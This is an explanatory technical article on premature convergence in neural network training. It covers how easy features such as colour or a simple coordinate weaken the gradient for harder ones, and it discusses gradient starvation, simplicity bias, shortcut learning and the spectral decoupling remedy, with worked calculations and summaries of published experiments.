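# Premature convergence in neural network training and the harder features it leaves unlearned

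## How training changes a network and why it might stop too soon

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Training starts from random weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and it repeats this thousands or millions of times. Networks usually learn simple patterns in their data before complicated ones. Premature convergence occurs when learning the simple patterns removes most of the error, and training then ends, or slows almost to nothing, before the network has learned the complicated patterns its task also requires.

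To study this, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated synthetic images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In one version, they matched colour to shape perfectly, so that either property was enough to give the right label. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. They then trained standard image classifiers on 4,900 of these images with seven possible labels. A feature is any function of the input that helps to predict the correct output, so colour and shape are both features here.

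The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With seven labels, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 1.95 (the natural logarithm of 7), and one that puts all its probability on the correct label has a loss of zero. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights,

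w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old),

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. One such update is a training step. Most programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Hermann and Lampinen used a common variant that rescales the step for each weight, with 64 images to a batch, so their 90 passes through the data (90 epochs) came to about 6,900 steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of such a run.

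Colour dominated when it competed with shape. After training, a simple linear readout could recover colour almost perfectly from the network's internal activations. It recovered shape much less well and, in two layers, less well than before training. When shape competed with texture, shape dominated. In both cases, the dominant feature was already the easier one to read out before training.

The update rule suggests why. In *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis gives this rule for the simplest case, a linear predictor with squared error. Each step moves the weights by η times the input times the current error. All the weights share the same error, so once the colour weights have brought it close to zero, the shape weights stop moving too, even if they haven't reached useful values.

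### Stationary points, saddles and plateaus

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops there. The point is a minimum if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a saddle point if some small change does.

The slopes of the loss can be zero whether or not a network has learned the correct output, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, with loss ½(1 − ab)². The slopes of the loss with respect to a and b are −b(1 − ab) and −a(1 − ab). Both are zero wherever ab = 1, where the loss is zero and the output is correct. Both are also zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.5 and the network outputs 0. This second point is a saddle, and raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.49.

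In this example, training can end at the saddle point only if the starting weights satisfy a = −b exactly. Those starting points form a line in a plane, and a random start has zero probability of landing on it. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves a similar result for a broader class of saddle points: the starting weights that lead to them form a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane. A run that begins at random should therefore not finish at a saddle of that class, but it can spend a very long time near one. When a and b are both 0.01, for example, the loss is 0.4999 and the slopes are only about 0.01 in magnitude, so training makes little progress for many steps.

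A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes, whatever the cause. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) notes that gradient descent slows near any stationary point, whether a minimum or a saddle. A network whose loss has flattened may therefore have nothing left to learn, or it may be about to learn much more.

### Four things people mean by "converged"

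Strictly, a run has converged when the gradient is zero, but theoretical work usually accepts a gradient smaller than a chosen threshold. The training procedure in *The staircase property* (2021), for example, stops once the weights reach such a point, called an approximate stationary point. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small network, trained on 8,000 examples, stopped improving at a training loss of about 0.082 instead of reaching zero. A learning rate that is too large can also stall the loss, because the weights bounce around a minimum without settling into it. The experimenters ruled this out by restarting from the final weights with a learning rate that shrank over time. The loss fell only to a little over 0.0815, so the network really had reached a stationary point. This was not obviously a bad place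 to stop, since the noise level in the data was 0.09 and a lower training loss would largely have meant fitting noise.

A run can also approach an optimum that it never reaches. With cross-entropy and two classes, the probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e^−m), where m, the margin, is how strongly the network's output favours that label. The slope of the loss with respect to m is about 0.007 when m is 5, 0.00005 when m is 10, and 0.0000003 when m is 15. It is never zero, so the best m is infinite. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on data with one easy and one harder feature, and in *Complexity Matters* they treat a margin of 15 as the likely ceiling for most practical runs. In their formula, the optimal reliance on the easy feature drops to zero only when the margin on the harder one is infinite, so every real run that has learned the easy feature stops with some of that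 reliance left.

Most often, though, "converged" means only that the loss curve looked flat, which is weak evidence that the weights have settled. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, followed the paths of networks through weight space and found that while the loss had apparently settled, the weights were still moving long distances through flat regions and had not reached a stationary point. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, start from similar findings that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the loss stays identical to the last printed digit for 1,000 steps while the size of the weights alternates between two bands. The bands are only about 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so the example is more a mathematical curiosity than a practical concern.

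Conversely, the loss can keep falling even when gradient descent cannot settle at a stationary point. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) explains that this happens when the loss surface curves too sharply around the stationary points for the chosen step size. The loss then falls unevenly, but it continues to fall in the long run. A loss curve can also flatten temporarily and then fall again. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer network on artificial sequences in which symbols interacted in groups of four. The test loss levelled off first at the loss of the best possible model of pairs, then at that of the best model of triples, before reaching its minimum.

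In the remaining sense, training stops because a rule ends the run. Hermann and Lampinen trained for a preset 90 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images. Another kind of rule, early stopping, ends the run when the held-out score stops improving. When a rule ends the run, the gradient may be any size. A simple check is to train for longer and see whether the loss improves. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) set some of their runs to 100,000 steps, then extended the training up to tenfold and saw no further improvement in the loss. This is some evidence that 100,000 steps were enough, but only for the length of the extension, as the sequence experiment above shows.

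### What makes one feature harder than another

The claim that gradient descent learns easy features first needs a measure of difficulty that researchers can apply before training. If "easy" only means "learned sooner", the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. Researchers use three measures, and each captures a different aspect of difficulty.

One thing that makes a feature hard to learn is the complexity of the function the network has to compute. Hermann and Lampinen define a feature's difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract it. In their second set of experiments, the inputs were 32-bit strings. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from one half of the string, but the harder feature, in the other half, required an XOR (whether two bits differ), which no linear layer can compute. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time.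 Even when the easy feature agreed only 80% of the time, the trained networks relied on it more than on the harder one.

A function can be simple to represent but very hard to find by gradient descent. The standard example is parity, the product of some hidden subset of d inputs, each +1 or −1. Theodosis points out that a network can represent parity with a number of units proportional to d, and that ordinary linear algebra recovers the hidden subset from about 2d examples. But no linear function of the inputs correlates with the answer, so gradient descent has nothing to build on and needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. Qiu and colleagues contrast parity with staircase functions, sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in which each term extends the one before. The time needed to learn a staircase grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, because learning the short terms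 helps the network learn the longer ones. They therefore measure a function's complexity by how gradient training behaves on it. This measure is closer to what matters but also closer to circular, though training on each feature alone at least ranks the features independently of any competition between them. They also list other measures from the literature, such as the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes or the amount of noise added to a feature.

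Another measure is the strength of the feature in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Earlier work had mixed the two. They generated inputs from two hidden features and varied the scale of each. When one feature had 64 times the amplitude of the other, networks favoured it even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of ordinary nonlinear units was enough to create it, and added depth increased it. The same bias appeared in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object encoded one feature. A standard image network favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less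 reliable guide to the label. Hermann and colleagues also include in availability a feature's "nesting", the number of nonlinear transformations that hide it in the input. Nesting is a form of complexity, so availability partly overlaps with measures of complexity.

How often a feature appears also affects learning. A feature that matters in one example out of a thousand contributes to one gradient out of a thousand. For artificial languages whose rules occur with unequal frequency, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) derives that the amount of data needed to learn each lowest-level rule is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency, so a rule that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data.

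Huang and colleagues combine the last two measures. In their mixture of regression tasks, a feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the feature's strength within that task, and the network allocates its limited width to features in order of utility. A feature from a rare task can therefore come before those from a more frequent one. For example, if one task makes up 80% of the data but its signal is spread over ten directions with a strength of 0.1 each, each of its features has a utility of 0.08. If another task makes up the other 20% and all its signal is in one direction of strength 1, that feature has a utility of 0.2, so the network allocates width to it first.

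Even the combined figure omits dependencies between tasks and the amount of training data. In one simulation in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the network learns the rarest of three tasks first because the other two depend on it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) shows that networks switch from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on another as the training set grows. The size at which they switch depends on how complex and how predictive both features are. It may also be hard to tell which measure matters in natural data. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks prefer common patterns, and appear to prefer simple ones only because simple patterns happen to be common.

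In language, a feature can be easier than another by complexity but harder by frequency. A rare keyword is simpler than the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject, because the network has to link one word to its usual surroundings. For agreement, it has to find the subject and ignore any noun in between, as in "the athletes near the bike know". But agreement is easier by frequency, since nearly every sentence gives the network practice in it, while the keyword may appear once in a million words.

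How often a word appears almost entirely predicts when a language model learns it. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four language models for a million steps each and measured when they learned each of 611 words. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal (negative log probability) had fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value the model eventually reached. Log-frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, compared with about 1% of the variation for children.

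Language models learn subject-verb agreement early in training, but in stages. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) examines checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. At first, the models favoured the more frequent verb form, "is" over "are", regardless of the subject. Roughly between steps 128 and 512, they began to follow the word just before the verb, which raised accuracy on simple sentences but lowered it on sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. Later, accuracy rose on all types of sentence until the end of training. The average over all types hid most of these changes and showed little improvement until steps 256 to 512. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), reports that models that predict masked words learn syntactic rules in roughly the first 20% of training.

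Frequency probably determines whether a network learns the keyword or the rule first, and a sufficiently rare keyword is learned after the rule. This is an inference, because neither timing study compared the two directly. Within the rule, complexity seems to determine the order of the learning phases.

A claim that a feature is "frequent" also needs to specify what is being counted, because the frequencies of a noun, a verb form and a grammatical rule are different numbers. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) found that a noun's frequency, over four orders of magnitude, had no relation to how well trained models handled its grammar. That fits with the models learning a rule once and applying it to any noun. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) likewise found that BERT, a widely used language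 model, got subject-verb agreement right for pairs that never occurred together in its training data. But when one form of a verb was much more common than the other, BERT tended to produce the common form even where the rule required the other.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for premature convergence can be stated in order.

1. Gradient descent learns the easy features first.
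2. The easy features remove most of the loss.
3. With most of the loss gone, the gradient that would build the harder features is weaker.
4. The run ends before the network has learned them.
5. The usual test, on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, does not show that they are missing.

If all five claims hold, a network can appear fully trained and score well while lacking something its task needs. Each is an empirical claim about a particular network and dataset, and any one can be false even if the others are true.

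The claim that networks learn simpler patterns before more complex ones has the broadest support. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) took images of one class and edited the brightness values of each pixel to match the statistics of another class. A dog edited this way still looks like a dog. Between about step 16 and step 4,096 of training, image classifiers assigned the edited images to the class whose pixel statistics they matched, but later they stopped doing so. Rende and colleagues found a similar pattern in text when they tested a language model on artificial versions of its training text that kept only the interactions among small groups of words. The model's loss on the simplest versions stopped improving after about 60 epochs, while its loss on versions with richer interactions kept falling. On ordinary photographs,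 *Shape or Texture* (2021) reports that an image network is sensitive mainly to texture at first and shifts towards shape later, although the number of internal dimensions that encode shape rose only marginally. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) goes further and proposes that different language models acquire skills in a consistent order.

Networks do not always learn the easy feature before the harder one. When Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions for both features, the networks learned them at the same time. A feature that researchers label a shortcut is also not always learned faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a test on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, in which the network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label and another more slowly.

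How much loss an easy feature removes depends on how often it is right, and the relation is steeper than one might expect. For an easy feature that matches a two-valued label in a proportion λ of the examples, Qiu and colleagues give the best possible predictor that uses only that feature, from which one can calculate the share of the initial loss it removes. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, once a network uses this predictor, the gradient for the harder feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be if the easy feature were uninformative.

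| How often the easy feature is right (λ) | Share of the loss it can remove | Gradient left for the harder feature | Accuracy on an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 96% | 60% |
| 80% | 28% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 53% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 4% | 99% |

An easy feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time still leaves nearly half of the loss. It removes most of the loss only when its accuracy is about 90% or higher. Below that, learning the harder feature can still reduce the loss a lot. Hermann and Lampinen saw this effect in their bit-string experiments, where the networks used the XOR when the easy feature was a poor guide.

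The weakening of the gradient in the third column is a form of gradient starvation, in which one feature slows the learning of another because it already accounts for the labels. Gradient starvation requires the two features to compete. In a staircase function, the easy terms are building blocks for the harder ones, so learning them strengthens the signal for learning those. Huang and colleagues found another way that learning easy material can help. In their mixtures of tasks, the common tasks produce large gradients until the network masters them, and those gradients overwrite whatever it has learned about a rare task. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, the remaining loss on them is small, their gradients fade, and the rare features can accumulate. The features in their experiments belong to different examples, while the table describes two features that explain the same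 label.

Training for longer helps some networks learn what they have missed, but not all. The networks that Qiu and colleagues trained eventually fit the harder feature perfectly, even with λ as high as 0.99, but they had an unlimited supply of fresh examples. With limited data, the same slowdown led to worse final performance. The narrow networks that Huang and colleagues trained learned a little about a rare task each time it appeared and lost it before the next appearance, and ten times as much training did not lower the loss. These networks needed more width, or data in which the rare task appeared more often.

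Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues describe how a network that relies on a shortcut usually does well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data and badly on other data. Exposing this reliance takes a separating test, made up of examples on which the shortcut and the other feature predict different labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a feature as a shortcut relative to another feature, and uses the network's performance on these conflicting examples as the evidence. An ordinary test set also contains conflicting examples unless the correlation is perfect. At λ = 0.9 they make up a tenth of the set, and the network scores 90% where 100% was possible. Anyone who knows what score is attainable will notice the shortfall. An ordinary test set fails to reveal the shortcut when it has very few conflicting examples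 or when nobody knows how high the score could be.

Stopping too soon is a problem when the easy and harder features are highly but not perfectly correlated. With a higher correlation, learning the easy feature removes more of the loss, the gradient for the harder one is weaker, and the test is less likely to reveal that the network hasn't learned it. But if colour and shape agree in every image, no training example requires shape, so a longer run has almost nothing to learn it from and the remedy is different data. At a correlation of about 99%, a few images are exceptions, and they would have taught the network the harder feature if training had continued.

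## How an easy feature weakens the gradient for a harder one

The table in the previous section gives the share of the gradient left for a harder feature once a network makes the best use of an easy one. A short calculation with two weights yields those shares and shows which training examples supply the remaining gradient.

### A worked example with two weights

Let the label y be +1 in half the examples and −1 in the other half. The easy feature u is also +1 or −1, and it equals the label in a share p of the examples (this p is the λ of the table). The harder feature v always equals the label. The predictor adds up the two features, with weights that both start at zero:

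f = a·u + b·v.

Its loss on each example is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

loss = log(1 + e^(−yf)).

The product yf is the margin. As the margin rises, the loss falls at the rate σ(−yf), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This rate equals the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong label, so one can read it as the remaining error on the example.

1. At the start, every margin is zero, so the remaining error is 0.5 on every example. Raising b raises all the margins equally, because v always equals y. The size of the gradient on b is therefore the average remaining error, which is 0.5.
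2. Now let a reach its optimum while b stays at zero. Where u agrees with the label, the margin is a and the remaining error is σ(−a). Where u disagrees, the margin is −a and the remaining error is σ(a). Raising a helps the first group and harms the second, so a settles where p·σ(−a) = (1 − p)·σ(a). Because σ(a)/σ(−a) = e^a, this happens at a = ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.2 for p = 0.9. The remaining error is then 1 − p on the examples that agree and p on those that conflict.
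3. The gradient on b is still the average remaining error. A share p of the examples has an error of 1 − p, and a share 1 − p has an error of p, so the average is 2p(1 − p).

The result is 0.5 at the start, 0.18 for p = 0.9, and about 0.02 for p = 0.99. It tends to zero as p approaches 1.

Half of the harder feature's remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, however rare they are. With p = 0.99, each of the 99 agreeing examples in a hundred has an error of 0.01, while the single exception has an error of 0.99. The exception therefore adds as much to the gradient as the other 99 examples combined. In batches of 64, the size Hermann and Lampinen used, about half the batches contain no exception.

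The gradient on b is weaker but still positive, so b grows, and as it does, the easy feature weakens its gradient less. With p = 0.9 and a kept at its best value throughout, the gradient on b when b reaches 2 is 55% of what it would be without the easy feature, up from 36%. This ratio approaches 60% as b grows further, or 20% if p = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues compute the same ratio and also find that the slowdown is less severe late in training. For p = 0.9, the easy weight falls from 2.2 towards 1.1. The easy feature's share of the total score approaches zero, but the weight itself does not, although Qiu and colleagues give its limit as zero.

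At p = 1 the easy weight has no finite optimum and keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that the output of a small network trained on separable data grows no faster than the logarithm of training time. In the two-weight example, logarithmic growth of a makes the gradient on b shrink in inverse proportion to time, so training ten times as long leaves about a tenth of the gradient.

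### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the easy feature reaches its optimum first. It wouldn't if both features were supplied as ready-made inputs of equal size, because the more reliable feature would then lead from the first step. The initial gradient on a is (2p − 1)/2, which is 0.4 for p = 0.9, and the initial gradient on b is 0.5.

In a deep network, earlier layers have to construct the harder feature from pixels or bits before any later weight can use it. The factor in the table applies to this construction too. Qiu and colleagues derive it for a network with one hidden layer, in which one part already makes the best use of the easy feature and the rest still outputs roughly zero. The factor there multiplies the gradient on every weight that could help build the harder feature. The two-weight example gives the same factor, since 2p(1 − p) is 4p(1 − p) times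 0.5.

But in a deep network the factor multiplies a gradient that may already be tiny. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis of the parity functions described earlier, adding two inputs to the hidden subset divides the initial signal on the relevant weights by a factor on the order of n, the total number of inputs. A parity of ten inputs therefore starts with a much smaller gradient than a parity of four, and the easy feature then reduces it further. The easy feature's own initial signal is proportional to p − ½, so a weakly correlated easy feature may have no initial advantage.

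A feature's size and frequency can also determine whether a network learns it first. Tachet des Combes and colleagues study a network whose two classes each consist of one repeated input. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence on an input is inversely proportional to the input's size times its class's frequency, so quadrupling either makes learning about four times as fast. They acknowledge that this setting excludes most of what makes deep learning hard, but it lets them calculate how much sooner the network learns one feature than another.

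Neither analysis covers a whole run from random weights to a finished network. Qiu and colleagues assume the state of the network at the start of each phase and calculate what happens next, so 4p(1 − p) describes the slowdown at one moment. The total delay may be longer or shorter than this factor suggests.

### Gradient starvation at the optimum

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset stop a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. They suggested that gradient starvation might help networks generalize, because networks converge to the simplest explanation first.

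Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a theorem. They define a feature more abstractly than "colour" or "shape". They consider a very wide network, whose weights hardly move from their initial values, so its output is nearly a linear function of the weights. For each training example, they list how sensitive the output is to each weight, multiply the list by the label (+1 or −1), and stack the lists as the rows of a matrix. The singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into three parts, U·S·Vᵀ.

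Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, a direction in the space of weights at right angles to all the others. The matrix S holds the features' strengths, s₁, s₂, and so on. Column j of U gives the amount of feature j in each example, and if every entry in the column is positive, the feature correlates perfectly with the label. The network's response to feature j, z_j, is the sum of all the examples' margins, each weighted by the amount of feature j in that example. A large response means the network relies on that feature to classify examples correctly.

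The loss in the theorem is the logistic loss plus weight decay, a penalty of μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At the optimum, the response is

z_j = (s_j²/μ) × Σᵢ U_ij αᵢ,

where αᵢ is the error that remains on example i, the same quantity as σ(−yf) above. The formula shows how one feature can starve another. Both draw on the same remaining errors. If a strong feature lowers the error on examples that also contain a weak one, it reduces the sum that determines the response to the weak one.

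Theorem 2 of *Gradient Starvation* concerns two features with s₁ greater than s₂ and a small overlap, so that each example consists mainly of one feature and contains a little of the other. It states that

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the optimum. In words, making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's response to feature 2. Without any overlap the effect disappears, because each feature then has its own examples.

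Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theory with two training examples that contain feature 1 in amounts 0.8 and 0.6, and feature 2 in amounts −0.6 and 0.8. They hold s₂ at 2 and raise s₁ from 2 to 6. With μ set to 1, their equations give a response to feature 1 that rises from about 1.5 to 3.6, while the response to feature 2 falls by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16.

The theorem describes the end of training, while the two-weight calculation describes one moment during it. In the linearized model, the loss with weight decay has a single minimum, which a long enough run reaches. The response to feature 2 is reduced at that minimum, so longer training would not restore it. The theorem does not cover delays in learning feature 2, because its proof follows a mathematically convenient path, and Pezeshki and colleagues note that only the endpoint is sure to match that of ordinary gradient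 descent.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: a linearized network, two classes, and two features with a small overlap. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the reasoning extends to more features taken in pairs, and they test it on ordinary networks. The linearized network is probably the most serious restriction, because it can only reweight the features it has at the start. The theorem therefore covers competition between existing features but not the construction of new ones.

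### Two crescents and a narrow gap

Their simplest experiment uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned to separate the classes in two versions of the data. In the first version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the second, a slight shift opened a gap of 0.1 between the crescents, just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network then classified the points almost entirely by their horizontal position.

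The network's training loss was close to zero, but its boundary ran so near the data that a small disturbance to a point could change the answer. Pezeshki and colleagues could not get the network to learn the curved boundary by training for longer, by changing the optimizer, architecture or coordinate system, or by adding three common regularizers: weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units) and batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network).

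The two versions correspond to the two sides of p = 1. Points misclassified by horizontal position sustain the gradient for vertical position, but if horizontal position predicts every label, that gradient shrinks along with the rest of the error. A shift too small to visibly change the data moved the network from one case to the other.

Whether the straight boundary counts as a failure depends on the test data. If new points come from the same two crescents, it will classify them about as well as the curved one. Pezeshki and colleagues note that when the easy feature is reliable at test time, starvation can protect a network from fitting weaker and noisier patterns.

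### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy that they call spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

loss = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢfᵢ)) + (μ/2) Σᵢ fᵢ².

They explain the idea with one example partway through training. The network can lower its loss on this example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident in the old feature also raises the outputs on every other example that contains it, which increases the penalty. In their equations, the feature strengths cancel, and the remaining error on each example no longer depends on the errors on other examples.

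With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary between the crescents. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on images with pixels changed to mislead the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%.

Their test on coloured digits is the most informative about features. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict a label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the part of the training set, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. Spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on images without colour.

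The penalized network still learned to follow colour, as the ordinary one did, since both scored 9.4% on test images with the digits erased and only the colour left. The ordinary network was completely confident on these images, and the penalized one was much less so. When a digit was present, its shape could therefore outweigh the colour in the penalized network.

The task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of faces, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group from 40% to 83%, but average accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%.

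These gains are probably larger than a user could expect in practice. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that they used the test conditions to tune the coloured-digit experiment, and they chose the face experiment's four settings to get the best result on the worst-performing group. The results still show that the training data contained enough information to learn the neglected features. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because a penalty on confidence keeps some error on every example in any network, whether or not the features interact as the theorem describes.

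The penalty can also fail when the easy feature always matches the label. On each example, the penalized loss has its minimum at one particular margin. If colour is either red or green and always matches the label, a network can produce that margin on every example from colour alone. It is then at the global minimum of the loss, with zero gradient on every weight, so further training does not teach it shape. The points in the crescents, by contrast, lie at varying distances from the gap. To give them all the same margin from horizontal position alone, the network would need a very sharp step, so using the vertical position as well is easier. Spectral decoupling seems to help when examples contain different amounts of the easy feature, or when some examples contradict it.

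Pezeshki and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they avoid gradient starvation. The two-weight example only partly supports this. With the loss ½(y − f)², the gradient on b starts at 1 and falls to 1 − (2p − 1)² once a reaches its optimum of 2p − 1. This is again 4p(1 − p), so the temporary slowdown is identical. The endpoints differ, because when p is below 1, squared error has its optimum at a = 0 and b = 1, where the predictor no longer uses the easy feature. At p = 1, squared error is worse for the harder feature, because the gradient on b reaches exactly zero as soon as the easy feature fits the labels.

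### Networks that ignore features they could learn

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. These datasets avoid an objection one could raise to the two crescents, that the vertical position alone is a poor guide to the label.

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's difficulty by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In the simplest feature, all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands along a line, and a classifier needs four pieces to tell them apart. For one dataset, they combined one simple coordinate with forty-nine 5-slab coordinates, then rotated the data so that no coordinate appeared on its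 own in the input.

To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers randomized one group of features at a time, replacing its values in each test example with values from randomly chosen examples. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their link with the label. They then measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

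Randomizing the simple coordinate reduced the score to 0.5. Randomizing all the complex coordinates together left it at 1 and the distribution of the network's raw outputs essentially unchanged, so the complex features did not affect its confidence either. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple feature when the data had 249 complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones to reach 100% accuracy, so neither the amount of data nor the networks themselves had prevented the complex features from being learned.

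The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck in 50,000 training examples. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits. Dropout, weight decay, changes of optimizer and training on deliberately disturbed inputs all left the complex features unused. Combining several independently trained networks did not help either, because each relied on the simple feature.

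Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a one-hidden-layer network and a simpler dataset with one simple coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a number of steps that does not grow with d, the number of coordinates, the weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate. The slab weights have barely moved, yet the network already classifies almost all new examples correctly.

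Their proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which is exactly zero once the margin on an example reaches 1, so that example then contributes no gradient. If the simple coordinate brings every example to that margin, training stops and the harder feature cannot be learned later. Under cross-entropy the gradient only approaches zero, so in theory training never stops completely. Tachet des Combes and colleagues favour the hinge loss for speed, since its gradient stays strong until the task is solved, but this doesn't help a feature that begins to develop only afterwards.

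In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that it could predict the label at most about 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature remained perfect. The networks reached 94 to 95% accuracy on test data but fell to chance when the simple coordinate was randomized. Shah and colleagues had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay for the best validation accuracy. The preference for the simple feature lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by about five points, all of which the networks could have gained by using features they were able to learn in isolation.

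### A delay that grows with the correlation

Qiu and colleagues got a more favourable result with an easy feature that matched the label even more often. Their inputs are strings of +1 and −1, divided into three groups. A harder function of the first group gives the label, an easier function of the second group agrees with the label in a chosen share p of the examples, and the third group is noise. This let them vary the difficulty of each feature and the correlation between the two separately. They call the harder feature "core" because it determines the label, and the easier one "spurious" because it only correlates with the label.

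They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples throughout and counted the epochs until its answers on balanced data had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. This corresponds to 97.5% accuracy without help from the easy feature, which is right only half the time there.

The delay changed little until p reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply. For parities, the network learned the core feature much more slowly above 0.9, but still learned it eventually, even at 0.99. The factor 4p(1 − p) accounts for part of this shape. If learning time were inversely proportional to the gradient, learning would take 1.6 times as long at p = 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes. The network learns the easy feature first only if the correlation is strong enough to give that feature the larger gradient at the start, and the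 easy feature is also harder to unlearn at high correlations.

Even an easy feature nearly as complex as the core feature noticeably slowed learning of the core feature, and simpler ones generally slowed it more. According to Qiu and colleagues, this is because a simpler feature reaches its optimum sooner, so the core feature spends more of the run with a reduced gradient.

With a fixed set of 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with a low correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A harder image task gave a similar result. The network had to tell cats from dogs while a second image, of a truck or a car, matched the label 95% of the time. It reached about 69% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 85% when the second image was uninformative.

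In the image experiments, networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs were far less sensitive to the strength of the correlation than networks with random starting weights. On Waterbirds, a randomly initialized network did not learn the birds at all. Pretraining probably helps because the network starts with much of the harder feature already learned. It then only needs to connect that feature to the output, which takes less gradient than learning it from pixels.

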